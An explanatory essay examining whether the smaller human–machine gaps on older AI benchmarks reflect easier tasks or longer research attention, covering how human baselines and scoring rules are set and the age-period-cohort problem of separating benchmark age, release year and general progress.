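# Benchmark age and the gap between human and machine performance

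## Why older benchmarks show smaller gaps: the question and where it came from

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks also include a human score, which gives a rough idea of how far machines are from human performance. Plots of benchmarks by release year often show a smaller gap on the older ones. This may be because older benchmarks are easier. It may also be because researchers have had longer to work on them, in which case the pattern has little to do with difficulty.

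The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding, in 2010. In one well-known item, the system reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to pick whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. People pick the trophy at once. With "small" in place of "big", the right answer becomes the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern built every item around a swap like this. A program that goes by word order alone will give the same answer to both versions, so it will get one wrong. The examiner picks one version of each pair at random, and a program that guesses scores about 50%.

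The state of the art on a benchmark is the best machine score reported by a given date. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. The gap is the human baseline minus the state of the art, in percentage points. It is zero at human parity and negative when machines score higher. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives human accuracy on Winograd schemas as around 95% and dates a machine score of 72.5% to May 2019. If that was the best machine score at the time, the gap was about 22.5 points.

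### The 2019 survey and its plot

Storks, Gao and Chai raised the question of age in a survey of benchmarks for natural language inference. These tasks require a system to draw conclusions that a text leaves unstated, often using knowledge about the world. Storks and colleagues collected the scores in October 2019. One of their plots shows the gap between human and machine performance by release year, for benchmarks that have a human baseline. The plot is now historical, and some of its data points were out of date almost immediately, but it shows the problem clearly.

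They found no statistically significant trend, so chance could easily have produced a tilt as large as the one they saw. They still read many of the points as signs of more progress on older benchmarks. The plot is weak evidence for that claim, but not worthless, because it has only one point per benchmark, and a modest trend can be real and still fail a significance test on so few points. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied a larger and much later sample of 60 benchmarks. They found that saturation rises with age, but the raw trend was again not significant. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, which is not the same as human parity.

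The survey also lists scores for eleven benchmarks that have a human baseline and on which researchers had tested the new pre-trained language models of 2018 and 2019. These models learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they see any training data for the task itself. Only BERT, a 2018 model from Google, has a score on all eleven. The gaps below are calculated from those scores.

| Benchmark | Released | Human (%) | Best model (%) | Gap (points) | BERT (%) | Gap for BERT (points) |
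|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 82.3 | 89.9 | −7.6 | 87.4 | −5.1 |
| CLOTH | 2017 | 85.9 | 86.0 | −0.1 | 86.0 | −0.1 |
| RACE | 2017 | 94.5 | 89.4 | 5.1 | 72.0 | 22.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 86.9 | 89.7 | −2.8 | 80.8 | 6.1 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 87.1 | 89.4 | −2.3 | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| SWAG | 2018 | 88.0 | 89.9 | −1.9 | 86.3 | 1.7 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 5.2 | 69.0 | 20.8 |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 10.4 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
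| DREAM | 2019 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 23.5 | 66.8 | 28.7 |
| Cosmos QA | 2019 | 94.0 | 67.1 | 26.9 | 67.1 | 26.9 |
| MC-TACO | 2019 | 75.8 | 43.6 | 32.2 | 42.7 | 33.1 |

The gap is at most 5.1 points for benchmarks up to 2018 and at least 5.2 for those from 2019. The pattern is clearer here than in the full plot, partly because the table leaves out some of the benchmarks that don't fit it. The change also looks more like a jump in 2019 than a steady increase. Every benchmark from 2019 had been public for at most ten months when Storks, Gao and Chai took their scores.

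The survey warns against concluding that the newer benchmarks are harder, since there may not yet have been enough time or enough people working on them. But it adds that they might be harder for machines because benchmark builders had begun to use adversarial filtering, which discards items that current models get right. Older benchmarks were not filtered this way. Elsewhere, the survey declines to rank benchmarks by complexity, on the grounds that the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

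### The benchmarks that did not fit

Release year cannot explain the differences in how machines compare with people on three of the benchmarks that Storks, Gao and Chai single out, because all three date from 2016. By October 2019, machines had solved one, outperformed people on another and, according to the survey, still trailed well behind people on the third.

The solved benchmark is bAbI, a set of twenty small reasoning tasks with 1,000 training items and 1,000 test items each. Software generated the text by simulating a world in which agents handle objects and turning the events into sentences. In one item, the reader learns that the kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of it, and has to give the route from the den to the kitchen (west, then north). A neural network called EntNet answered 99.5% of all the questions correctly. Storks, Gao and Chai attribute this score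 to the artificial text, which is so simple and regular that a model can learn most of what the test requires from the training items. Their explanation is convincing, but it concerns the benchmark's difficulty rather than its age, since text generated this way would have been easy for a neural network whatever year it came out.

Machines had overtaken people on SQuAD 1.1, a benchmark of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The survey quotes two human scores, 77.0% and 82.3%, and the best model beat both. The large training set helped, and so probably did the benchmark's popularity, which the survey covers in a separate plot of leaderboard submissions. The human score is also lower than it might be, because people lost points mostly by leaving unnecessary words out of their answers, which reflects the scoring rule more than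 the difficulty of the questions.

The Story Cloze Test is the one benchmark on which the survey shows a large gap. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) describes the task, in which a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, a couple visit a carnival, and at the Ferris wheel the man gets down on one knee. The system has to choose between an ending where he proposes and one where he wipes mud off his boot.

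A year later, *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program could do fairly well without reading the story. Crowd workers had written a right and a wrong ending for each story, and their style differed between the two. Wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average, against 8.75) and had more negative words, such as "hates". A simple linear classifier that used only the length of the endings and their sequences of words and characters chose correctly 72.4% of the time. The best system at the time scored only 2.3 points higher, while human judges scored 100%.

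Storks, Gao and Chai suggest that this discovery put researchers off. The online leaderboard from which they took data had received no entry for over a year. They may well be right about the leaderboard, but work on the task had continued. *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT* (Li, Ding and Liu, 2019) reported 91.8% in May 2019, five months before the survey's cut-off, and compared its system with several others from 2018 and 2019. It also reported 90.3% on a revised version of the test, designed to remove the stylistic giveaway. The result on the original version leaves a gap of 8.2 points, smaller than four of the five gaps for 2019 benchmarks in the table above. So the Story Cloze Test was much less of an exception than it looked, and the out-of-date leaderboard is a likely reason.

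The Winograd Schema Challenge is older than the other three benchmarks but still had a large gap in the survey. The standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences, and Storks, Gao and Chai attribute the gap mainly to this small size, since neural networks struggle to learn from so few examples. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the collection was kept small partly on purpose. The test was meant for programs said to have solved pronoun reference in general, and its creators saw no point in training a program specifically on Winograd schemas. New schemas were also hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three pairs an hour.

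Later results fit this explanation. The systems that eventually made progress started from large pre-trained language models, and some were then trained further on other Winograd-style sentences, so their training data came from elsewhere. By November 2019, a month after the survey's cut-off, the best score had reached 90.1%.

Storks, Gao and Chai also suggest that expert authorship made the schemas harder to game than text by crowd workers. They are partly right, but experts left shortcuts too. Kocijan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 37 of 273 sentences (13.6%) could be solved by simple word association. For example, if a storm brings a tree down on a roof, the word "repair" suggests the roof rather than the tree.

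### Two readings of the same pattern

Suppose that the tilt in the plot is real. The reading on which older means easier goes roughly like this:

1. On a given date, researchers can run the same models on old and new benchmarks alike.
2. If the same models come closer to the human baseline on one benchmark than on another, the benchmark with the smaller gap is easier for machines.
3. Gaps are smaller on older benchmarks.
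4. Therefore older benchmarks are easier for machines.

Differences between the best scores on different benchmarks partly reflect which models researchers have tested on each one. Researchers can run the same models on every benchmark but mostly don't. For Cosmos QA, the survey lists scores from only two pre-trained models, GPT and BERT. For RACE, it also lists three later models, the best of which scores 17.4 points above BERT.

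The BERT columns in the table avoid that problem, and the gap is still larger on the newer benchmarks. BERT scores an average of about 5 points below people on the six benchmarks from 2016 to 2018, and about 32 points below on the five from 2019. The best available models average about 2 points above people on the older group and about 20 points below on the newer one. So a delay in trying newer models on newer benchmarks cannot be the main reason for the difference.

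This favours the difficulty reading, but less than it might seem to. BERT's makers reported results on GLUE, SQuAD 1.1 and SWAG at its release, so they presumably had those benchmarks in mind while they developed the model. And anyone who built a benchmark in 2019 could run BERT on it first and keep the items that it got wrong. Such a benchmark is certainly hard for BERT, but it is much less clear whether it is hard on any scale that doesn't depend on the benchmark's release date.

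The reading on which older means more worked on has a different structure:

1. The state of the art on a benchmark never falls, and it rises whenever someone tries a better method on it.
2. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more attempts researchers have made on it.
3. So, of two equally hard benchmarks, the older one will usually have the smaller gap on any given date.
4. Therefore smaller gaps on older benchmarks do not, on their own, show that newer benchmarks are harder.

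This argument is harder to refute because its conclusion is more modest. Its weak point is the assumption that a benchmark that has been public for longer has had more attempts. The Winograd Schema Challenge had been public for about five years when its only formal competition took place in 2016, and six systems entered. The best scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems where random guessing would be expected to get about half right. SQuAD 1.1, released that same year, drew far more work in its first three years. If effort is what closes gaps, release year is a poor stand-in for it, and a plot against release year would blur the effect. That may be one reason the survey's trend is so weak.

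Besides these two readings, three other factors could explain the smaller gaps on older benchmarks. One is selection at release, because builders tend to publish benchmarks that current models fail. Another is exposure, because an older benchmark's items have had more time to end up in training data. The third is general progress, because models improve across the board, which raises scores on many benchmarks without work aimed at any one of them.

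## The gap: how the human and machine scores are measured

The gap is smaller on older benchmarks, but its size depends partly on how researchers measured it. Both the human and machine scores reflect choices that vary between benchmarks, and some of these choices can turn a machine's lead into a deficit.

### Who the humans are

RACE is a set of nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. In *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) answer 500 of the questions, and the workers scored 73.3%. Lai and colleagues doubted that every worker had read the long passages carefully, so they also checked by hand what share of the questions were unambiguous and had a correct answer. They called this share, 94.5%, the ceiling for human performance, but it comes from checking the questions, not from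 experts taking the test.

A machine that scores 88% on RACE leads people by 14.7 points if the human score is the crowd workers' 73.3%, but trails by 6.5 points if it is 94.5%. Published comparisons disagree in this way. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, used 94.5%, so the best RACE model in their data trails people by 5.1 points. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, ranked people 21st on the RACE leaderboard, almost 20 points behind the best system, which is possible only if the human score is the crowd workers'.

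Strictly speaking, only the crowd workers' score is a human baseline. If that score replaces the 94.5%, the best RACE model of October 2019 leads by 16.1 points, and machines are ahead on all six of the 2016–2018 benchmarks in the table of 2019 scores. BERT's average deficit on those six falls from about 5 points to about 2. This sharpens the contrast between older and newer benchmarks, though careful readers would probably score between the crowd workers' score and 94.5%.

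Pooling people's answers also raises their score. The task in SWAG is to choose which of four endings best continues a video caption. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) reports 82.8% for one crowd worker, 85% for a majority vote of three and 88.0% for a vote of five. The paper's first author took the test as the "expert" and got 85.0%. BERT scored 86.3%, which is below the vote of five but above both scores for people answering alone. All of these human scores come from 100 questions, a sample so small that chance can easily move a score of 88% by six points in either direction.

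The human score depends even more on who answers when the questions need specialist knowledge. For the competition problems in MATH, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores from many benchmarks, lists 40% for a computer science PhD student and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 60.3%, about 20 points above the student and 30 below the medallist.

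Different groups of experts can get different scores on the same benchmark. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark's original paper gives an expert score of 81.2%, from people who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant fields. OpenAI later recruited PhD-level experts, who scored 69.7%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 was the first model to surpass these recruited experts. o1 scored 77.3% with a single answer per question, which is 7.6 points above the recruited experts but 3.9 points below the expert score in the original paper.

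### The conditions of the test

SuperGLUE combines ten language tasks, and its human scores were measured in several ways. According to Declerck and colleagues, people answered only a sample of the questions on almost every task, while machines answered the full test set. On one task the human sample was 3% of the test. Some human scores are based on majority votes, and one is an average of individual scores. Disclosed pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the machines' larger leads. This is plausible, but it's hard to tell because the tasks differ in many other ways.

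Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is "true". A person who understood the passage would answer "false" and lose the point. A machine might still get the point by picking up statistical quirks that the training and test items share. The researchers conclude that there is no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, or that people were still better.

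*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the conditions of a test affect human scores. Using 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, it varied whether people saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and whether they read the question before or after seeing the image. Human accuracy was 66.9% in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest, and the difference reached 24 points on one benchmark. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people did in the hardest condition, and 6 scored higher than people did in the easiest.

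Few benchmark builders would choose a condition as extreme as an 80-millisecond glimpse for a human baseline, but seeing the question first raised people's accuracy by 5.2 points even when they had unlimited time. The way images are displayed also matters. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants never scored above 60.6%, although they had only two options. They could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see.

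Most benchmark papers don't report enough to settle such questions. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit. A plot of gaps for these benchmarks would therefore omit about half of them, and readers could not check most of the rest.

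A 2025 review by Wei and co-authors reached a similar conclusion about human baselines in AI evaluation generally. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support robust comparisons between people and machines. The review includes a checklist for improving them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also calls for developers to report how many people took the test, how they were recruited and under what conditions they took it.

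### Scoring rules and tasks that favour machines

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had at least three people mark the answer to each test question. They treated one person's answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. People scored 77.0% on exact match, which requires the same stretch of text, ignoring punctuation and articles. In a typical mismatch, one person marks "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". People scored 86.8% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. *FQuAD* (2020) reports a larger difference between the two measures on a French counterpart, with human scores of 75.9% on exact match and 91.2% on F1.

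Exact match probably lowers human scores more than machine scores. A model trained on tens of thousands of marked answers can learn where annotators usually end an answer, whereas a crowd worker sees only brief instructions. The human answer being scored is also taken from the answer key, so it has one fewer reference answer to match than the model's answer does.

*NewsQA* (2016), the paper for a rival benchmark, used a different method and reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, compared with the 90.5% that SQuAD's makers found on their development set. The 77.0% is for version 1.0 of SQuAD, while for version 1.1 *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) gives human scores of 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1. The best model in its comparison trailed humans by 3.7 points on exact match, which puts it at 78.6%, above the older human score of 77.0%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates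 human parity on F1 to September 2018, three months later. The date of parity therefore depends on the version and scoring rule used.

Some tasks inherently favour machines. In the Children's Book Test, the reader sees 20 sentences from a children's book and picks the missing word in the next one from ten candidates. For *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) had 15 native English speakers try a tenth of the questions. When the missing word was a preposition, people scored 70.8% and the best language model 80.6%. Hill and colleagues suggest that several prepositions often fit and that people prefer the less frequent one. Only the book's original word counts as correct, so a model that has learned which prepositions are common has an advantage. On common nouns, people scored 18.6 points higher than the best model. The size and sign of the gap therefore depend on the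 mix of missing words in the test.

### How the machine took the test

Developers can also choose how many attempts a machine gets. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt per problem. Its score was 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The first increase comes from the same kind of pooling that raised SWAG's human score from 82.8% to 88.0%. A fair comparison would pool answers for both humans and machines or for neither, and benchmark tables often don't show whether scores are pooled.

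Training on the task matters even more. In COPA, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, a system chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. The best specialised system scored 99.4%, while Declerck and colleagues cite 58.0% for ChatGPT with no task-specific training. Guessing would give about 50%. The first score measures what machines can do after training on the task, and the second measures what a general model can do without it, so the two kinds of score are not comparable on one plot.

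### Points, shares and odds

Suppose that researchers agree on both scores. They still have to choose a scale, and percentage points leave out how far machines have come. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post on the blog of the company Contextual AI, Kiela, Thrush and co-authors rescale each machine score X as follows:

(X − human) / |start − human|

Here "start" is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every benchmark begins at −1 and reaches 0 when machines match human performance. Adding 1 gives the share of the initial gap that machines have closed. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses the same data with the start at −100, but its series ends in 2023.

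Another option is to measure the gap in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks on which people score 90% and the best machine scores 80%.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine score at launch (%) | 40 | 75 |
| Gap now (points) | 10 | 10 |
| Gap now (log-odds) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
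| Score on Kiela and co-authors' scale | −0.20 | −0.67 |
| Share of launch gap closed | 80% | 33% |

Benchmarks A and B have the same gap, but machines have gained 40 points on A and only 5 on B. This matters for the 2019 plot because Storks and colleagues read smaller gaps as signs of more progress. A gap in points can't show how much machines have improved, because it doesn't include their starting score. An older benchmark may have a small gap because the gap was already small at launch.

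The share of the launch gap also has a weakness, because it depends on how hard a benchmark's makers tried to beat it. Rajpurkar and colleagues launched SQuAD with a fairly simple model that reached an F1 score of 51.0%. Within about four months, other researchers had reached 70.3% with a neural network. The human score was 86.8%, so a later model at 80% has closed 81% of the gap if the starting point is the first model, but only 59% if it is the second. Any problem with the human baseline also affects the scale. The best model in the original RACE paper scored 44.1%, so on Kiela and co-authors' scale a machine at 88% is at −0.13 if the human baseline is the ceiling of 94.5%, and at +0.50 if it is the crowd workers' score.

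Log-odds give more weight to differences near the top, where a few points can mean a large change in the number of errors. In the 2019 scores, the gap is 10.4 points on HellaSwag and 32.2 on MC-TACO, but in log-odds the gaps are almost equal, at 1.33 and 1.40. The scale can also change which benchmark has the larger gap. If the human score on RACE (2017) is 94.5%, its gap is 5.1 points, nearly the same as the 5.2 on SuperGLUE (2019). In log-odds, the gap is 0.71 on RACE and 0.47 on SuperGLUE. The clean split between benchmarks up to 2018 and those from 2019 therefore depends partly on the scale.

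Log-odds have drawbacks too. They are infinite at 100%, the human score on two SuperGLUE tasks, and they stretch the part of the scale where errors in the answer key matter most. Points are the easiest to read and probably the best default, as long as the starting score appears next to them.

### Parity and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. This can happen while they are still below the human baseline, and a benchmark can also keep separating them long after they pass it. Many writers nonetheless treat saturation and human parity as the same thing. Kiela and co-authors, for instance, call a benchmark saturated when machines begin to surpass people on it.

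Word in Context, a SuperGLUE task, is saturated, although models have not matched human performance. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In the leaderboard scores that Declerck and colleagues reproduce, the top five models score between 77.1% and 77.7%, and people score 80.0%. The test has 1,400 questions, so chance could easily account for the differences between the models. The human score is the average of individuals' scores, and a majority vote might well have put people further ahead.

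Machines matched human experts on GPQA well before the benchmark was saturated. o1 passed OpenAI's recruited experts in September 2024. In a later announcement, OpenAI gives the expert baseline as 70% and reports 92% for GPT-5.2, about two years after GPQA's release in November 2023. Models were still making large gains on the benchmark more than a year after they had passed that baseline. A plot of the gap between human and machine scores would show GPQA only as a point below zero.

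### Whether human baselines have changed over time

If newer benchmarks tend to have stronger human baselines, their gaps will be larger even when the machines do equally well. The table shows who set the human score on some well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Released | Source of the human score | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.0 | 2016 | One crowd worker per question | 77.0 |
| RACE | 2017 | Crowd workers; share of valid questions | 73.3; 94.5 |
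| SWAG | 2018 | Vote of five crowd workers | 88.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | Vote of about five crowd workers | 86.9 |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | Vote of five crowd workers | 95.6 |
| MMLU | 2020 | Crowd workers; authors' estimate for experts | 34.5; 89.8 |
| MATH | 2021 | PhD student; olympiad medallist | 40; 90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | Two groups of PhD-level experts | 81.2; 69.7 |

The source of the human scores seems to have shifted from single crowd workers to votes, and then to experts. Eight examples are too few to prove this, and these are far from a random sample, but a shift in this direction would produce the tilt in the plot. SQuAD switched from one person's answer to a majority vote between versions, and its human exact-match score is higher for version 2.0, even though that version added questions with no answer.

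The move to voting probably had too small an effect to explain the 2019 pattern. It raised the human score on SWAG by 5.2 points, while the average gap for the best models differed by more than 20 points between the older and newer benchmarks in the table of 2019 scores. It could still produce a weak trend like the one in the full plot. The move to experts could matter much more for later benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the expert and non-expert scores are 55 points apart.

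On very hard benchmarks, the gap is small even for a weak machine, because people do badly too. When teams of mathematics undergraduates and subject experts tried problems from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, they solved 35% of them between them in four and a half hours.

The way models are tested has also changed. Kiela and co-authors note that after GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, researchers began to test models with few or no worked examples instead of training them on each benchmark, and that scores then rose somewhat less steeply. This change would also tend to leave larger gaps on newer benchmarks.

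These changes are hard to separate from changes in subject matter. Most of the average-person scores the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected come from common-sense tests, while the expert scores come mainly from science and mathematics. A direct check would have the same groups of people take old and new benchmarks under the same conditions. Kang and colleagues' experiment comes close, since it used one protocol for ten benchmarks, but only three have a published human score to compare. On those three, the published scores are 2, 13 and 38 points above their participants' best scores.

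## Age and release year: why one plot cannot tell them apart

Even if researchers had measured every human baseline in the same way, a plot of gaps by release year would not show why older benchmarks have smaller gaps. A benchmark's age is the measurement year minus its release year, so when all the scores come from 2019, every benchmark from 2016 is three years old and every benchmark from 2018 is one year old. The gap would rise from left to right across the plot if newer benchmarks are harder, but also if gaps shrink as benchmarks get older.

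Exact dates don't separate age from release year, because age is still the measurement date minus the release date. Even with data from 10,000 benchmarks, researchers would know the slope of the line precisely but not which explanation is correct. Storks and colleagues discuss their plot as evidence about benchmark age, although its axis shows release year. The two labels are interchangeable when all benchmarks are measured on the same date, but the choice of label can make one explanation look more natural than the other.

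### The same problem in the study of people

Demographers and epidemiologists call this the age-period-cohort problem. The period is the date of measurement, and a cohort is a group of people born at the same time. For benchmarks, the cohort is the release year. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, trace this kind of analysis back to at least the 1860s. They count hundreds of articles on it, perhaps thousands, and find little agreement on how to do it. Hall, Mairesse and Turner (2007), in *Identifying Age, Cohort, and Period Effects in Scientific Research Productivity*, also faced the problem when they studied the output of French physicists.

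Tuberculosis is the classic example. In twentieth-century records from a single date, death rates from the disease appeared to rise with age, which suggested that people became more vulnerable as they got older. *Year of Birth Effects in the Historical Decline of Tuberculosis Mortality* (Davenport, 2013) describes how the Norwegian physician Andvord challenged this reading in the 1920s. He compared people born at the same time and argued that every generation's adult death rate peaked in early adulthood. On this view, older people had high death rates only because they came from generations with higher rates at every age.

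Even with data from many years, two later analyses of the same population, Massachusetts, reached opposite conclusions. Sacher assumed that differences between the early generations were negligible and found a steady decline with calendar date. Mason and Smith assumed that age had the same effect in two adjacent age groups of young people, and found strong differences between generations and almost no effect of calendar date.

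Davenport's own analysis favours the date as the explanation. The decline began in many age groups at once wherever the records go back far enough to show its start. Women's death rates also showed little sign of the generational pattern. This analysis is more convincing than either earlier one because it relies on when the decline began rather than on an assumption chosen to make the model solvable.

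### What a single plot measures

A simple model of the gap makes the problem precise:

G(c, t) = m + d·c − r·(t − c) − p·t

G is the gap, in percentage points, at measurement date t for a benchmark with release year c. Both c and t count years from some starting year, and m is the gap of a benchmark released and measured in that year. The other letters are rates in points per year:

- d is the rise in difficulty from one release year to the next. It also absorbs any trend in how builders set human baselines, such as the apparent shift from crowd workers to experts.
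- r is the amount by which a benchmark's own age reduces its gap.
- p is the amount by which general progress reduces all gaps.

Collecting the terms in c and t gives:

G(c, t) = m + (d + r)·c − (r + p)·t

In a plot made at one date, t is the same for every benchmark, so the last term shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, which is d + r.

The table shows both cases for a plot made in 2019, with 2016 as the starting year and m = 20. In one column, each year's new benchmarks are 5 points harder than the previous year's, and age has no effect. In the other, difficulty stays the same, and the gap shrinks by 5 points for each year of a benchmark's age. Each sum lists the terms of the model in order.

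| Release year | Age in 2019 | Rising difficulty (d = 5, r = 0, p = 5) | Effect of age (d = 0, r = 5, p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 20 + 0 − 0 − 15 = 5 | 20 + 0 − 15 − 0 = 5 |
| 2017 | 2 | 20 + 5 − 0 − 15 = 10 | 20 + 0 − 10 − 0 = 10 |
| 2018 | 1 | 20 + 10 − 0 − 15 = 15 | 20 + 0 − 5 − 0 = 15 |
| 2019 | 0 | 20 + 15 − 0 − 15 = 20 | 20 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 20 |

A straight line through the best 2019 scores for the eleven benchmarks in the earlier table rises by about 9 points per release year. If the model holds, d + r is about 9 for those benchmarks, but any two values with that sum would produce the same slope.

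Statistical controls don't separate age from release year. Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts saturation from a benchmark's age, its test set size and several other properties. Age and test set size had the most consistent effects. The researchers attribute the effect of age to years of repeated optimisation against a fixed target, though they say their analysis does not directly identify the cause. Because their scores come from a single snapshot of leaderboards, each benchmark's age is the snapshot date minus its release date. The coefficient for age therefore also includes the effect of any change over the years in how people build benchmarks.

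Akhtar and colleagues found that multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but also younger, at 32.9 months on average against 48.9. They conclude that the age difference explains most of the gap in saturation. That may be right, but newer benchmarks may also differ in design, and data from a single point in time can't separate the effects of age and design.

### What repeated plots add

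A new plot every year adds information, but not enough to separate r from p. When the date moves forward by a year, every benchmark also gets a year older, so its gap falls by r + p, and researchers can see only the total. In the example above, the total is 5 points a year in both columns. By 2021, the 2016 benchmark would have a gap of −5 and a new benchmark a gap of 20, whichever explanation is true.

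However many plots researchers make, they get only two equations:

d + r = slope of each plot

r + p = yearly fall in each benchmark's gap

Adding any number to two of the unknowns, d and p, and subtracting it from the third, r, gives a solution that fits equally well. Fosse and Winship give the general form of this rule for age, period and cohort. Bell (2020) gives a simple example in *Age Period Cohort analysis*. If age, date and year of birth each raise a health score by 1 point a year, the data look exactly as they would if date alone raised it by 2 points a year.

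Comparing the gaps of benchmarks at the same age, such as brand-new benchmarks from successive years, gives d − p. This quantity is useful, but it is the first equation minus the second, so it does not provide a third equation. Cancer researchers use the equivalent quantity, which Rosenberg and Miranda-Filho (2024), in *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research*, call the net drift.

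Benchmark builders often aim for a large gap at launch. *SuperGLUE* (2019), for example, left out tasks on which BERT was already close to human performance. If every new benchmark starts with a gap of 20 points, difficulty is rising exactly as fast as general progress. In the table above, the two rates are both 5 in one column and both 0 in the other, and the launch gap is 20 throughout.

### What would break the tie

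If researchers know one of the three rates, they can work out the other two. Suppose the slope of each plot is 5 points per release year and each gap falls by 7 points a year. If an outside measurement showed that d = 3, r would have to be 2 and p 5. The table lists measurements that would identify each rate, and assumptions that could replace them.

| Rate | Outside measurement | Assumption that would replace it |
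|---|---|---|
| d (difficulty) | Difficulty of old and new benchmarks on a scale unaffected by their age | Builders worked in the same way throughout, so d = 0 |
| r (a benchmark's own age) | Scores on an old benchmark compared with scores on new items written to the same recipe | Nobody targeted the benchmarks or trained on their items, so r = 0 |
| p (general progress) | Scores on fresh tasks of constant difficulty, written anew each year | Models did not improve in general over the period, so p = 0 |

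The assumption that p = 0 is untenable for any recent period, and the other two assumptions are doubtful for most benchmarks. Measurement is more promising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models together, without using dates. This gives information about both d and p. But the estimates come from benchmark scores, so if years of work have raised the scores on an old benchmark, it will look easier than it was. A fully independent measure of difficulty could not rely on the scores of models whose developers had time to adapt them to the benchmark.

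One option is to test a model finished before any of the benchmarks came out. Nobody could have tuned it to them or trained it on their items, so r would be zero and the slope would equal d. BERT predates the 2019 benchmarks but not the earlier ones. Even a model that predates them all would give a misleading result if benchmark builders had used it to choose their items.

Researchers who can't measure a rate exactly can often narrow its range. Fosse and Winship recommend this approach because it needs weaker assumptions. With a slope of 5 and a yearly fall of 7, r is between 0 and 7 if neither age nor general progress widens gaps. Since d = 5 − r, difficulty then rises by at most 5 points a year or falls by at most 2. If researchers also assume that benchmarks don't get easier, r is at most 5 and p is at least 2. It is riskier to assume this, because it is part of what the plot was supposed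 to show.

Some methods seem to solve the problem without any outside information. The economists Heckman and Robb, quoted in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* (Winship and Harding, 2008), complained that analysts "want something for nothing". Bell gives the example of relabelling 18-year-olds as 19, which breaks the exact link between the variables and lets software produce an answer. Sorting benchmarks into "up to 2018" and "2019 onwards" while recording their ages in months would do much the same thing. The result would depend heavily on where the analyst drew the boundary, and different choices of this kind can give very different answers that fit the data equally well.

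### What bends and jumps can show

With plots from several dates, only straight-line trends can't be attributed to age or release year specifically. Statisticians have known this since at least 1983, according to *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019). In a single plot, any bend could also come from either one.

The jump between 2018 and 2019 in the table of eleven benchmarks could be due to release year or age. Builders may have changed how they made benchmarks in 2019, for instance by using adversarial filtering. Or every benchmark may have a large gap in its first year, before researchers have had time to work on it. The two explanations would produce the same plot in 2019 but different plots by 2021. The table shows a simplified case with no other trends.

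| Release year | Gap in 2019 | Gap in 2021 if design changed in 2019 | Gap in 2021 if only first-year gaps are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2020 | – | 20 | 0 |
| 2021 | – | 20 | 20 |

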